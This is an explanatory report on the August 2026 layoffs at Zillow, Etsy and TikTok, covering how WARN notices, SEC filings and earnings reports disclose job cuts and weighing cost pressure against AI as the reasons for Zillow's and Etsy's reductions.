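# Job Cuts at Zillow, Etsy and TikTok in Summer 2026

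## What happened, and how does a layoff become public?

In August 2026 the property site Zillow, the craft marketplace Etsy and the video app TikTok announced layoffs. In a layoff, an employer ends jobs for its own business reasons rather than because of workers' poor performance. Zillow's announcement came first, on Tuesday 4 August, when its chief executive, Jeremy Wacksman, wrote on the company's website that just over 500 people would lose their jobs. The trade publication Inman broke the news, according to Real Estate News' *Zillow cuts 500+ roles ahead of Q2 earnings release* (2026).

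Etsy disclosed its cut of about 220 people on Wednesday 5 August, in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. According to Etsy's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a board committee approved the plan on 3 August, before Zillow announced anything. TikTok USDS JV, the joint venture that runs the app in the United States, notified Tennessee that it would close its Nashville office on 5 October, with the loss of 250 jobs. Asher (2026) passed the notice on to local officials on 5 August, the same day as Etsy's disclosure, in *Employee Dislocation Notification*, a memo from the state's labour department.

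Two more TikTok cuts became public later in the month. On 17 August The Irish Times (2026) reported that TikTok appeared likely to cut about 300 jobs in Dublin. On 18 August TikTok filed a notice with Washington state covering 75 jobs in Bellevue, near Seattle. *TikTok cuts 75 jobs in Seattle area, hitting e-commerce teams* (Bishop, 2026) reported the filing the next morning.

Zillow makes most of its revenue from services related to home sales, largely by charging estate agents for the customers it sends them. Online Marketplaces' *Zillow Q2 2026* (2026) attributes $549 million of the second quarter's $772 million in revenue to the for-sale business, including mortgages, and $209 million to rentals. Etsy takes fees from people who sell handmade and vintage goods on its site. TikTok sells advertising and takes a commission on goods sold through TikTok Shop, its in-app shopping service.

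At the end of that first week, on 8 August, IBTimes UK's *Tech Layoffs in 2026 Already Beat Last Year's Total* (2026) grouped the cuts with one at Google. It put all four in the context of the count kept by Layoffs.fyi, a public website that tallies reported layoffs at technology companies. By that count, 2026 had already passed the total for 2025. The headline said Google, Zillow and TikTok were cutting "hundreds", which is true of the three together but not of Google alone, which cut 52 workers in Washington state, according to Fast Company's *Tech layoffs August update* (2026).

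### The company's own statement

Outsiders learn about these cuts from four kinds of source: the company's statement, the notice it files under layoff law, its earnings report, and press reports that rely on unnamed staff. The statement usually comes first, and the people who made the decision choose how much it explains. Online Marketplaces' *Zillow Cuts 500 Jobs Ahead of Second Quarter Earnings* (2026) reprinted a passage in which Wacksman wrote of "a disciplined cost structure" and "the right people in the right positions". The property trade site Elite Agent pointed out that Zillow did not confirm which teams would shrink, how much the cut would affect its Seattle headquarters or what severance it was offering. TikTok explained even less, with a spokesperson giving one sentence about closing its Nashville site "to streamline our operations", which The Next Web's *TikTok is cutting 250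 jobs, including moderators* quotes.

Companies with shares on a US stock exchange also have to report important events to the SEC between their quarterly reports, on Form 8-K. These forms are usually more useful than a chief executive's post. Etsy's includes the estimated cost of the cut, a completion date of the end of September, and the number of people the company expected to employ afterwards. Its stated reason, simplifying the company's structure to speed up decisions, is as general as the others. Etsy also attached part of the message it had sent to employees.

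### The WARN notice

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act is the US federal law on advance notice of large layoffs. A WARN notice is the document an employer must send to its workers and to the state. The detailed rules are in *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989), part of eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. They work roughly as follows.

An employer first has to be big enough. The law covers businesses with at least 100 employees, leaving out part-timers, a category that takes in anyone who has worked there for fewer than six of the past twelve months. (A business also qualifies if its 100 include part-timers but together they work at least 4,000 hours a week.)

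The cut must also be large enough to count as a closing or a mass layoff. A closing is the shutdown of a site, or of a distinct unit within it, in which 50 or more full-time workers lose their jobs within 30 days. A mass layoff is any other cut in which at least 50 full-time workers at a single site lose their jobs, provided they make up at least 33 percent of the full-time staff there. The percentage doesn't matter if 500 or more people at the site lose their jobs.

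Under the percentage test, many layoffs require no notice. For example, if an employer lays off 60 of an office's 300 full-time staff, or 20 percent, from various teams, the federal rules don't require notice. If the same 60 people make up one operating unit and the employer shuts it, the cut counts as a closing and the employer must give notice. An employer that cuts in small batches has to add up the cuts over 30 days, and in some cases over 90, unless it can show that the batches had separate causes.

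An employer that meets these tests must give at least 60 calendar days' notice to the affected workers or their union, to the state and to the chief elected official of the local government. Workers are normally paid during the notice period. Zillow told affected staff on 4 August that they would leave on 5 October, and TikTok gave notice in Tennessee on 5 August of a closure, also on 5 October. The dates probably match only because sixty days from either notice falls on a weekend, and 5 October is the following Monday. With this much notice, a layoff reported in August may not put anyone out of work until the autumn.

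The notice to the state must list:

- the address of the site and a company contact
- whether the cut is permanent or temporary, and whether the whole site is closing
- the date of the first departures and the schedule for the rest
- the job titles affected, with the number of people in each
- any union involved, and whether workers have "bumping rights", which let a senior worker take a junior colleague's job

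That list doesn't include the reason for the cut. Federal rules require a reason only when an employer gives less than 60 days' notice, for instance because of a natural disaster or the sudden loss of a major customer, or when it later postpones the date. An employer may also send the state a shorter version with only the site, the contact, the first departure date and the number of workers, as long as it keeps the other details available on request. Public records of two layoffs can therefore differ greatly in detail. The Tennessee memo on TikTok gives a number, an address and a date, but no job titles. Bishop could see from the job titles in the Washington notice on the Bellevue cut that nearly all the jobs were in TikTok Shop and Global E-Commerce.

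### What Washington state adds

Zillow is headquartered in Washington State, which has had its own layoff law since 27 July 2025. The law covers smaller employers and smaller cuts than the federal one. According to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 5525* (2025), it applies to employers with 50 or more full-time staff and defines a mass layoff as the loss of 50 or more full-time jobs within 30 days, regardless of their share of the workforce.

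The 50 employees don't have to work in the same place either. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) pointed out this difference from federal law, and the statute's definition of a mass layoff, which Counsel Stack reproduces, has no single-site limit. The Washington Employment Security Department's guidance for employers, *When Washington's version of the WARN Act applies*, still describes a mass layoff as one at a single site, but the statute is the better authority. The difference from federal law may explain why Google's cut of 52 jobs, which were spread over several Washington facilities, became public. A cut like that would probably have needed no notice under the federal test, though employers sometimes file when they don't have to, and the department encourages them to do so if in doubt.

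Washington employers must also include more in the notice. According to the employment law firm Littler, they must name the workers who hold the affected jobs and state whether the layoff results from, or will result in, relocating or contracting out the employer's operations or the workers' positions. The state removes the employees' details before posting a notice online but leaves in the statement about relocation and contracting out.

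Washington state requires a layoff notice to disclose when work is moving elsewhere. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, found in Zillow's notice that some of the terminations involved "the relocation or contracting out of operations and/or employee positions", which Zillow had not mentioned publicly. GeekWire described the document as a filing under the federal act, but only the state law requires that disclosure.

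Zillow's wording follows the statute's almost phrase for phrase, so it amounts to little more than a yes. It leaves open how many of the 91 Washington jobs it applies to, whether the work is going to another Zillow office or an outside contractor, and in which country it will be done. Neither the federal list nor the Washington one includes automation or AI, so an employer can complete both without mentioning either.

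### Why the filings do not add up to the total

Those 91 jobs were about 18 percent of Zillow's cut. The other 400 or so people worked elsewhere and may never appear in a public document. Zillow has let most staff work remotely since 2020, and even the Washington group included people working from home around the state. If an employer lays off 400 remote workers spread evenly over 20 states, each state has only 20 of them, below the usual threshold of 50, and quite possibly no state receives a notice.

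American layoff notices don't cover jobs abroad. The federal rules exclude foreign sites, and Washington State's law counts only people employed in the state. TikTok's two American notices from August total 325 jobs, but they leave out Dublin, where the company was cutting nearly as many.

Filings can also make a total too high. *Major layoffs of 2026* (Mullick, 2026) lists about 16,000 corporate layoffs that Amazon announced in January and, as a separate item, 2,200 from a Washington filing in February. The filing came about a week after the announcement, so some or all of the 2,200 may be among the 16,000, in which case adding the two figures would count those people twice. The number in a notice is also sometimes a maximum. For example, Zillow employees in Washington who accept another role at the company before 5 October will keep their jobs.

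The company's own figure is normally the best available worldwide total, and readers can use the notices to check part of it and fill in detail. TikTok's cuts are harder to total because the public figures come from separate notices and reports in three places.

### The earnings report

Zillow and Etsy are listed companies, so they publish their results every quarter, and both did so on 5 August. TikTok is not listed and publishes no earnings report. These reports show whether a business was growing or shrinking when it cut jobs, and often what it expects to spend and save, but they seldom show who left or who does their work now.

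Three accounting terms come up repeatedly. A restructuring cost is a one-off expense, such as severance pay, that a company books when it reorganises. An annualised saving is what the cut would save over a full year, measured against a recent quarter's spending. Companies often state the saving in terms of EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation), a measure of operating profit.

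In a hypothetical example, a company lays off 50 people who each cost $40,000 a quarter in pay and benefits. Its quarterly spending falls by $2 million, an annualised saving of $8 million. It pays each person $50,000 in severance, for a restructuring cost of $2.5 million. If everyone leaves on 1 October, the company saves only $2 million before the year ends, less than it paid in severance, and saves the full $8 million the following year. If it then hires 20 people at the same cost, the annual saving shrinks by $3.2 million, but the $8 million in the original announcement does not change.

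Zillow's executives told investors that the August layoffs would save $75 million a year in EBITDA, relative to second-quarter spending, RISMedia reported. The Close's *Zillow Cuts More Than 500 Jobs as Q2 Revenue Rises 18%* (2026) gives a figure of $36 million for restructuring and impairment costs. That figure can't be used as the cost of the August layoffs, because it covers the second quarter, which ended five weeks before they were announced. It also includes impairment, which is a write-down in the value of assets and is unrelated to severance.

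### Reports from unnamed staff

Employees who talk to reporters can supply details that official documents lack. The New York Times, in a passage quoted by Social Media Today, said it had seen a copy of the email sent to TikTok's Nashville staff, and several workers who asked for anonymity said they had been logged out of their company devices. The Tennessee memo gave no job titles, but press coverage reported that the Nashville office housed part of TikTok's content moderation team, which screens violent and explicit videos. TikTok's statement left this out, though it matters to the question of whether software will take over the work.

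The email is stronger evidence than the recollections because a reporter can check a document. Workers are good witnesses to what happened to them and what their office did, but much less reliable on why the company made its decision unless they sat in on it. Readers can't tell how close an unnamed source was to that decision.

A headline can suggest a reason for a layoff that the company has not given. On the day of Zillow's announcement, the Seattle television station KIRO 7 ran *Zillow slashes 500+ jobs as company leans harder into AI* (2026), while a company spokesperson was telling GeekWire that AI did not drive the layoffs. Many readers will take "as" to mean "because" and read the headline as an AI attribution, the claim that AI was a reason for a job cut. But "as" can also mean only "at the same time as", so the headline does not strictly contradict the spokesperson. Repetition makes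 an AI attribution look better supported than it is. The Next Web and Social Media Today both drew on the same New York Times report about Nashville, so their articles count as one source for the points they took from it.

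## Why did Zillow cut about 500 jobs?

Cost is the best-supported explanation for Zillow's layoffs. The company's spending was growing slightly faster than its revenue, and its executives expected revenue growth to slow in the second half of 2026. AI may have made the cut easier, as Wacksman hinted to investors, but no public evidence shows that AI was the reason.

Wacksman's 4 August post was titled "How we're organizing for the path ahead", according to BAM's *Zillow Cuts 500+ Employees Ahead of Its Q2 Earnings Report* (2026). He wrote that Zillow kept outperforming a flat housing market, and that it had to "work differently" to keep growing. In the long passage that Online Marketplaces reproduced, he gives cost discipline and efficiency as the aims, but doesn't mention AI or explain what working differently would involve.

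Zillow cut about 7 percent of its workforce, which GeekWire put at 7,058 on 31 March. Many reports called this Zillow's second round of the year, because about 200 people had left in January. Zillow described those exits as performance-related and part of its annual review, so they weren't layoffs in the usual sense.

Zillow also replaced most of the people who left in January. Its headcount at the end of March was only 10 lower than at the end of 2025, and *Zillow Lays Off 500 Employees Ahead of Q2 Earnings Announcement* (Larsen, 2026) noted that the company had 200 open positions after the January exits. In August, by contrast, executives promised investors that the savings would last and said they had also scaled back future hiring. If Zillow replaces nobody this time, its headcount should fall to roughly 6,550.

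### The jobs in Washington state

The notice Zillow filed in Washington state gives the most detailed picture of who left, though it covers only 91 people. Most of them were senior, with few in junior jobs. GeekWire counted five directors, three senior directors and 14 people at principal level (a rank for very experienced specialists), along with many senior managers.

More than a third of the 91 roles were in product and engineering. The most common title was senior product manager, with seven, followed by senior software engineer, software engineer and senior user-experience researcher, with four each.

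Cutting directors and senior managers fits Zillow's stated aim of moving faster, since decisions then pass through fewer people. But senior staff probably cluster at the company's headquarters in Washington, so the list may make the whole cut look more senior than it was. Zillow hasn't disclosed which teams the other 400 or so people worked in.

At least five of the Washington jobs involved AI. They included a senior machine learning engineer, a senior manager of machine learning engineering and an "annotation lead", a job associated with labelling data to train AI models. Five jobs out of about 500 are too few to show whether Zillow was replacing staff with AI. A company doing that might want to keep the people who build it, but would need fewer of them if it rented its models from an outside supplier.

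The word "elimination" in Wacksman's post is a little misleading for the jobs that Zillow is relocating or contracting out, because somebody else will do the work. Zillow also saves less on those jobs, since it still has to pay a contractor or a new employee elsewhere.

### What the cut saves, and what it costs

On Zillow's second-quarter earnings call on 5 August, chief financial officer Jeremy Hofmann said he expected the restructuring to save $75 million a year (Zillow Group, 2026). He put the savings at $140 million when counting planned hiring that Zillow would no longer do.

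Zillow booked $36 million in costs in the second quarter and expected another $23 million to $28 million in the third. The second quarter ended before the August announcement, but Hofmann told investors that the $36 million related to the actions announced the day before, so it counts toward the total.

Zillow's planning was probably well advanced by the end of June, because it booked severance costs early. US accounting rules let a company record some of these costs before it tells its staff, once it will probably have to pay them and can estimate the amount.

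The figures below follow from Hofmann's numbers, taking the cut as 500 jobs.

| Measure | Result | Working |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per job cut | about $150,000 a year | $75m ÷ 500 |
| Total one-off cost | $59m–$64m | $36m + $23m to $28m |
| One-off cost per job cut | $118,000–$128,000 | total cost ÷ 500 |
| Payback time | 9.4–10.2 months | total cost ÷ $75m a year |
| Saving from hiring that won't happen | $65m a year | $140m − $75m |
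| Share of the $140m due to that hiring | 46 percent | $65m ÷ $140m |

The figure for savings per job is correct only if all of the $75 million comes from cutting the 500 jobs. Hofmann attributed the $75 million to a restructuring that "included" the job cuts, so some of it may come from elsewhere, such as software licences or office space.

However, $150,000 probably understates what an average employee cost Zillow, because its version of EBITDA excludes share-based pay. That pay came to $75 million in the second quarter (coincidentally the same as the yearly saving). At that rate, each of its 7,058 employees receives an average of about $42,000 a year in shares. If the people who left received an average amount, the saving per job would be closer to $190,000.

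Even that amount looks low for the senior product managers and principal engineers on the Washington list, whose salaries and benefits alone may well have exceeded it. One possible explanation is that the 400 jobs elsewhere cost less on average. Another is that technology companies often record part of their engineers' pay as an investment in software, which EBITDA leaves out.

The one-off cost per job seems high for severance alone. Zillow's results list the $36 million only as restructuring costs, and Hofmann didn't break it down. If part of it is an asset write-down, which uses no cash, Zillow would recover its cash outlay sooner than the table suggests.

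If the payback period starts on 5 October, when the Washington employees' pay was due to end, the saving would cover the cost in July or August 2027, provided that Zillow doesn't refill the jobs. This assumes that the $75 million saving already accounts for what Zillow will pay the people who take over the relocated and contracted-out work. If it doesn't, giving 50 of the jobs to contractors at $100,000 a year each would reduce the saving by $5 million a year and lengthen the payback period by up to a month.

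Payback would take only about five months if measured against the full $140 million, but that calculation is too favorable to Zillow. Only $75 million of the total is a cut in actual spending. The other $65 million is money Zillow had planned to spend, and outsiders cannot see that plan. A company can report a large saving just by dropping a very ambitious hiring plan.

If each new employee would have cost the same $150,000, the $65 million in dropped hiring corresponds to about 430 positions, nearly as many as Zillow cut. This is a rough estimate, because Hofmann didn't say how many people the company had intended to hire, or by when. Companies don't have to file notices about planned jobs they never fill, and layoff counts leave those jobs out too.

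### Why cut jobs while revenue was growing?

Ryan McKeveny, an analyst on the call, asked Hofmann why Zillow was cutting jobs now, when its strategy seemed to be working, and what types of roles were affected. Hofmann replied that the company had seen opportunities to move faster and control costs, and that he expected no effect on its growth projects. He didn't say which roles were affected. The accounts are more informative than his reply, which added little to Wacksman's post.

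Zillow Group (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $772 million, up 18 percent from $655 million a year earlier. EBITDA rose from $155 million to $176 million. Running costs, calculated as revenue minus EBITDA, rose 19 percent, from $500 million to $596 million. Because costs grew slightly faster than revenue, EBITDA fell from 24 to 23 percent of revenue.

Costs actually grew slightly more, by 21 percent, when legal spending on an antitrust case is included. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, had brought the case against Zillow, which spent $10 million fighting it that quarter. Zillow began leaving this expense out of its cost figure the same quarter.

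GeekWire attributed the extra spending to rental listings, loan officers for Zillow's mortgage business, advertising and legal bills. Executives had told investors in May that spending would ease in the second half of the year. Before the results came out, GeekWire pointed out that cutting payroll was one way to keep that promise.

Zillow also expected slower growth. Hofmann forecast third-quarter revenue about 11 percent higher than a year earlier, compared with 18 percent growth in the second quarter. The housing market was part of the reason. Most of Zillow's buyers need a mortgage, and the company had earlier expected lending for home purchases to stay flat but now expected it to fall.

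The other part was a change in how Zillow charges estate agents. Agents paid for introductions to buyers under the older model, but under the newer one, Zillow Preferred, they pay when a sale closes. Zillow also hopes to sell the buyer a mortgage, but it generally books that revenue 6 to 12 months after the introduction. By August, 61 percent of introductions went through Preferred, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Hofmann said each introduction earned more under the new model, but the switch would hold back reported revenue growth in the short term.

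If costs had kept growing at 19 percent while revenue grew at 11 percent, Zillow's profit margin would have shrunk quickly. Hofmann had promised investors that it would grow. His forecast implied that cost growth would fall to mid-single digits by the fourth quarter, and the company's longer-term target was an EBITDA margin of 45 percent, almost double the current one. This is strong circumstantial evidence that the "disciplined cost structure" Wacksman cited was a reason for the cuts.

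The layoffs were only part of Zillow's effort to control costs. A saving of $75 million is about 3 percent of its yearly running costs at the second-quarter rate. Slowing cost growth from 19 percent to mid-single digits required much larger savings, including from less hiring.

The switch to Preferred may also have changed which employees Zillow needed. Wacksman wrote that the cuts reflected "the strides we're making in our strategy", and Hofmann also linked them to it on the call. Staff who supported the older advertising model would be obvious candidates for cuts, but this is a guess without a list of the teams affected.

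Zillow's other stated reason, speed, is harder to assess because the accounts don't measure how quickly a company makes decisions. The senior titles on the Washington list are consistent with an attempt to remove layers of management, but they're also what one would expect if the company simply wanted to save money and started with highly paid employees.

#### The quarterly loss

The restructuring caused Zillow's $4 million net loss for the quarter, so the loss does not explain the layoffs. Without the $36 million restructuring cost, the company would have made a profit of about $32 million, ignoring tax. It had earned $46 million in the previous quarter.

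#### Legal bills

The FTC case concerned a $100 million deal that made Zillow the exclusive provider of listings for large apartment buildings on the websites of Redfin, a rival property portal. Zillow spent $26 million on the case in the first half of 2026, and a trial was due in late August. These legal costs added to the pressure on profits, but they seem a poor reason on their own to cut 500 permanent jobs, because they were small next to running costs of nearly $600 million a quarter and would end when the case did.

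#### The share price

Zillow's shares had fallen more than 47 percent in 2026 by the day of the announcement, according to Real Estate News. In May, Hofmann had called the decline a "dislocation", meaning that the market had temporarily mispriced the company. No executive publicly linked the layoffs to the share price, but Hofmann did present the savings to investors.

Zillow's costs also affected its share price. Earlier in the year, the company forecast first-quarter EBITDA of $167.5 million, while analysts had expected $182.7 million. Forgash (2026) reported in *Zillow Profit View Misses on Cool Housing Market, Legal Costs* that legal costs and spending on the Redfin partnership contributed to the shortfall, and that the shares fell 8.6 percent after hours. Pressure from shareholders may therefore be part of what executives meant by cost discipline.

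The layoffs didn't help Zillow's shares that week. According to Real Estate News' *Zillow beats Q2 forecasts with 18% spike in revenue* (2026), the shares fell in after-hours trading on 5 August even though revenue had beaten expectations. The company's forecast of slower growth, published that afternoon, may explain the drop.

#### Share buybacks

From January to August 2026, Zillow spent $826 million buying back its own shares, including $200 million in the second quarter. That was about 11 times the annual saving of $75 million from the layoffs, and nearly four times the $223 million of free cash flow (by Zillow's own measure) it had generated so far that year.

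The buybacks rule out the explanation that Zillow cut the jobs because it couldn't afford them. It still had $682 million in cash and investments at the end of June. But the buybacks don't show that Zillow cut jobs to fund them. Buying back shares doesn't affect EBITDA, so stopping would not have improved the profit margin that executives were trying to raise. Job cuts and buybacks both tend to raise earnings per share, the first by lowering costs and the second by reducing the number of shares, so management could have chosen both to please shareholders.

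### What Zillow said about AI

Zillow had been promoting its use of AI for months before the layoffs. In March, Zillow (2026) published a summary of Wacksman's television interviews that emphasised how AI was improving efficiency. In April, he told property executives that the company was retraining employees to use AI in their work and that the gains "are small, but they're compounding". On the May earnings call, he told investors, "We are rapidly becoming an AI-native company."

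As soon as Zillow announced the cuts, therefore, reporters asked whether AI had played a role. Real Estate News received no immediate response, and a Zillow spokesperson referred Larsen to Wacksman's post without answering specific questions. KIRO 7 ran a headline about Zillow leaning "harder into AI" but acknowledged in the article that the company hadn't said whether AI was involved.

Later the same day, a Zillow spokesperson told GeekWire that AI did not drive the layoffs. Earlier reports don't contradict this denial, since they describe what Zillow had said up to that point. Articles online may still carry the older version.

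The next day Wacksman brought up the layoffs unprompted while talking about AI. Nicholas Jones, an analyst at the bank BNP Paribas, had asked how Zillow balanced the pace of new features against the cost of running AI models. Wacksman replied that Zillow was releasing products faster than it had in a long time. He said that as its teams made better use of AI tools, they were adding 30 to 40 percent more code to the company's shared software with no loss of quality.

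He then discussed AI Mode, Zillow's conversational search tool, before turning to the restructuring. He suggested that the pace of progress was why Hofmann had described the changes as a way to manage costs and become leaner without giving up growth projects. "It's really about getting to the future faster," he said.

The answer shows that Zillow's chief executive saw some connection between faster software development and a smaller workforce. The most natural reading is that he was reassuring investors that Zillow could employ fewer people and still release new products on schedule if its engineers were producing more. On that reading, AI made the cut less risky, but the motive was still to reduce costs.

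Wacksman didn't go as far as saying that Zillow let engineers go because AI had left it with more than it needed. He was speaking off the cuff, and he connected the two subjects too loosely to safely infer that one caused the other.

The 30 to 40 percent figure also tells us little because Wacksman didn't say what date the increase was measured from, or whether it was per engineer or for the whole company. If Zillow had hired more engineers over the same period, some of the extra code would have come from them. More code also doesn't necessarily mean less work for people, because a company can use the extra capacity to build more.

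Faster coding also couldn't account for most of the jobs on the Washington list. Only somewhat more than a third were in product and engineering, and those included product managers, who don't usually write much code. AI could have affected other jobs in other ways. Hofmann said on the same call that AI was making employees more productive and helping the mortgage business process loans more efficiently, but he didn't connect either effect to the layoffs.

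The spokesperson's denial and Wacksman's answer can both be true. AI could have contributed to the layoffs even if it "did not drive" them. The denial also covered only the layoffs, and $65 million of the planned saving came from hiring that Zillow had dropped. If AI was letting existing staff do more, the company could easily have planned to recruit fewer people as a result. Nobody on the call asked about this.

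Each statement also suited its audience, since investors tend to like hearing that AI is making a company efficient, while the public and remaining staff don't like hearing that it is eliminating jobs. Without internal documents, neither statement deserves much weight on its own. The figures on costs and growth are better evidence, and they are enough to explain the cut without AI.

AI could also compete with Zillow if people asked an AI assistant to find them a home instead of visiting property sites. Zillow's traffic fell 2 percent in the second quarter, to an average of 239 million users a month, but the company said that traffic across its industry had also fallen. *Zillow CEO's reality check on AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) reported in November Wacksman's view that most people won't want AI agents to do their house hunting. No public statement links the layoffs to this risk.

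### What happened in the third quarter

On 4 November, Zillow reported results for July to September that were worse than it had forecast. Mortgage rates had risen nearly a percentage point between the start of the quarter and early October, to around 7.5 percent. According to *Zillow Group Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Sanders, 2026), revenue grew 7 percent to $724 million, short of the $745 million to $760 million that Hofmann had predicted in August. Rentals kept growing quickly, but residential revenue, which comes mainly from estate agents, fell 4 percent.

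Running costs were $542 million, up 6 percent from a year earlier but below the forecast of $560 million to $565 million. Hofmann credited the restructuring and cost management.

The layoffs probably explain little of that difference. Hofmann issued his forecast the day after Zillow announced them, so he had presumably already taken them into account. The timing also limited the savings that quarter. A saving of $75 million a year comes to just under $19 million a quarter, and the Washington staff stayed on the payroll until after the quarter ended. Even if Zillow classed all pay during the notice period as a restructuring cost, which its EBITDA excludes, the saving for August and September would have been only about $12 million.

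Yet running costs fell by $54 million from the second quarter to the third. Most of that drop must have come from other sources, perhaps lower advertising spending, slower hiring, or costs that fall when Zillow arranges fewer loans.

The net loss of $158 million has little to do with the layoffs. FinancialContent's *Why Zillow (ZG) shares are trading lower today* (2026) reported that the loss included a legal settlement, without identifying the case. Quartr's *Zillow Group (Z) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) also attributed the loss to settlement costs. The case may have been the one brought by the FTC. The parties had settled that case by 25 August, when *Redfin ordered to reinstate listings, hire staff for the service* (Veiga, 2026) reported that the terms required Redfin to hire staff for its rental listings.

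Zillow's adjusted profit, which leaves out share-based pay, restructuring and some other items, was $124 million, which is $282 million better than its net result. If share-based pay was about the same as in the second quarter and restructuring costs matched the August forecast, those two items explain about $100 million of the gap. The settlement probably accounts for most of the remaining $180 million or so.

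Zillow's shares fell another 8.5 percent the day after the results, leaving them down 52.6 percent for the year. The company also cut its forecast of full-year EBITDA from $730–760 million to $655–690 million. The midpoint fell by about $72 million, nearly as much as the layoffs should save in a year.

Zillow's fourth-quarter outlook was also weak. The company expected revenue of $635 million to $665 million, roughly the same as a year earlier, whereas its full-year forecast in August had implied $695 million to $720 million for the quarter. Management was planning for continued economic pressure into 2027, so investors are likely to keep asking for lower costs, and further job cuts wouldn't be surprising.

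Zillow kept expanding its AI products after the layoffs. About a fifth of signed-in users could use AI Mode in August, and all of them could by November. But a company can expand a search tool for its customers without using AI to replace its staff.

Sanders' account of the November results gives no new headcount. A figure for the end of September would be hard to interpret because it could still include people due to leave on 5 October. The year-end count, which Zillow should publish early in 2027, will be more useful. If it is close to 6,550, Zillow has probably kept most of the jobs closed. If it is back near 7,000, the company has refilled them, as it did after January, and much of the promised saving will depend on whether the new employees cost less than the old ones.

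## Why did Etsy cut 220 jobs after a strong quarter?

Etsy's chief executive, Kruti Patel Goyal, said the company needed a simpler organisation with different skills, and most of the public evidence fits that. Her explanation is weaker on why the new organisation had to be 12 percent smaller. She denied that cost or AI was the motive. Etsy could afford to keep the staff, but it counted on the savings. Etsy plausibly didn't replace the 220 people with software, but AI was one reason it wanted different skills.

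### The terms of the cut

Etsy announced the layoffs with its second-quarter results on 5 August. Most of the jobs were in product and engineering.

According to Human Resources Director's *Not AI-driven* (2026), Etsy promised departing employees at least 16 weeks' pay, with more for longer service, and up to 12 months of healthcare support (or a cash stipend outside the United States). They would also get a payment towards their 2026 bonuses and the shares they were soon due to receive, pay for unused leave, and help with immigration.

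Etsy estimated that the cuts would cost $35 million, mostly in cash, or about $159,000 per person. Basic severance was 16 weeks' pay, which would account for the full amount only if the average salary were more than $500,000 a year. The bonuses, shares, healthcare and long-service payments must therefore make up much of the cost.

The 12 percent almost certainly leaves out Depop, the second-hand fashion marketplace that Etsy sold to eBay. Etsy completed the sale on 30 July, four days before the board committee approved the layoffs. The company expected to have about 1,600 employees after the layoffs, which implies about 1,820 before, and 220 is 12.1 percent of 1,820. Reverb, a marketplace for musical instruments, had left the group on 2 June 2025, according to Etsy (2025).

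The Depop sale made the 220 job cuts a larger percentage of Etsy's workforce, but didn't add to their number. If Depop had employed 400 people, for example, the same cut would have been 10 percent of the combined workforce. Etsy's older headcounts include some employees who now work for eBay, so comparisons with them will show a drop of more than 220.

### How strong was the quarter?

Etsy's revenue was $668.3 million, above the $649.1 million that analysts had expected, according to *Etsy cuts 220 jobs to sharpen focus and accelerate growth* (Dunham, 2026). *Etsy to cut 12% of workforce despite strong quarterly results* (Mullick, 2026) reported that Etsy also raised its forecast for the year's growth in merchandise sales, the value of everything sold on its site, from low single digits to mid-single digits.

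Merchandise sales on the Etsy marketplace rose 7.5 percent from a year earlier, the third straight quarter of growth. Morton put EBITDA at $195 million, or 29.2 percent of revenue, in *Etsy Lays Off 220 Employees, Cutting 12% Of Workforce In Restructuring*. Etsy had 87 million active buyers, 0.4 percent fewer than a year earlier but about 350,000 more than in the previous quarter.

Some coverage made the quarter look much worse. EcomCrew, a trade blog for online sellers, reported that merchandise sales grew only 1 percent and that a profit of nearly $29 million had turned into a loss of $46.7 million.

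Etsy's loss came from businesses it had sold, which probably also explain the low growth figure. Retail Insight Network (2026) attributed the overall loss to a $160.9 million loss from discontinued operations, linked to the Depop sale. Without discontinued operations, Etsy would have made about $114 million, up from about $45 million a year earlier on the same basis. The 1 percent growth figure probably compares a quarter without Reverb to one that included two months of it.

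Etsy didn't need to cut jobs to stay profitable. It was in a better position than Zillow, whose costs were growing faster than its revenue.

### Goyal's case for reorganising

Goyal had been describing problems at Etsy since she became chief executive at the start of 2026. In Etsy's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), she wrote that buyers and sellers still valued what the marketplace offered, but the company had "not consistently translated that strength into our customer experience".

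She was partly criticising an organisation she had helped to run. She had worked there since 2011. As president and chief growth officer, she had been in charge of engineering, marketing and strategy, according to *Etsy's new CEO cracks down on AI listings* (Wahba, 2026).

In her August memo to staff, she argued that Etsy's first priority had been to start growing again. Now that it was growing, she said, it needed a different team, culture and organisation to reach "the next level of growth".

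Goyal mainly blamed Etsy's structure, saying that work passed between too many teams and decisions took too long. Etsy told shareholders it would have fewer layers of management and give each team broader responsibilities. CX Dive reported that Goyal also promised "really strong cross-functional teams" on the earnings call.

A cross-functional team brings together people with different jobs to work on the same thing. Changing how Etsy ranks its search results, for instance, might take a product manager, a designer, a search engineer and a data specialist. If they belong to four departments with separate priorities, any department can delay the change. On a single team, they share priorities and can settle most questions themselves.

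Goyal also explained the timing in a part of the memo headed "Why now", which Steiner (2026) quoted at length in *Etsy Announces Layoffs after $1.4 Billion Infusion in Cash*. She said the company could act "from a position of strength" instead of reacting to trouble later. Etsy was also about to start planning for 2027, and she didn't want teams to plan around a structure that management already knew would change. The second reason is more convincing because it explains why the announcement came in August.

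These are reasonable grounds for reorganising, but they don't fully explain the layoffs, because a company can merge teams and keep everyone. Removing layers of management would make some managers redundant, but Etsy's filing doesn't give the number of managers among the 220. The other cuts need another explanation, such as cancelled projects, skills Etsy no longer wanted, engineers getting more done, or a wish to spend less.

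### Was it about cost?

Goyal told staff that savings were "a consequence of these changes, but they are not the objective". She said the work hadn't started with "a cost reduction target or a goal of making Etsy smaller". Etsy also called the restructuring "not a cost cutting move" in the shareholder letter, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Etsy Cuts 12% of Workforce to Move Faster*.

Etsy seems to have given no dollar figure for the savings from its layoffs, although Zillow told investors how much its own would save. Morton reported that Etsy's improved forecast for the year, an EBITDA margin of 29 to 30 percent, already included the savings.

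If each job cost $150,000 to $250,000 a year in pay and benefits, the layoffs would save roughly $33 million to $55 million a year. Etsy would recover its $35 million in 8 to 13 months, provided it didn't refill the jobs. At the second quarter's rate of revenue, the savings would add 1.2 to 2.1 percentage points to its profit margin.

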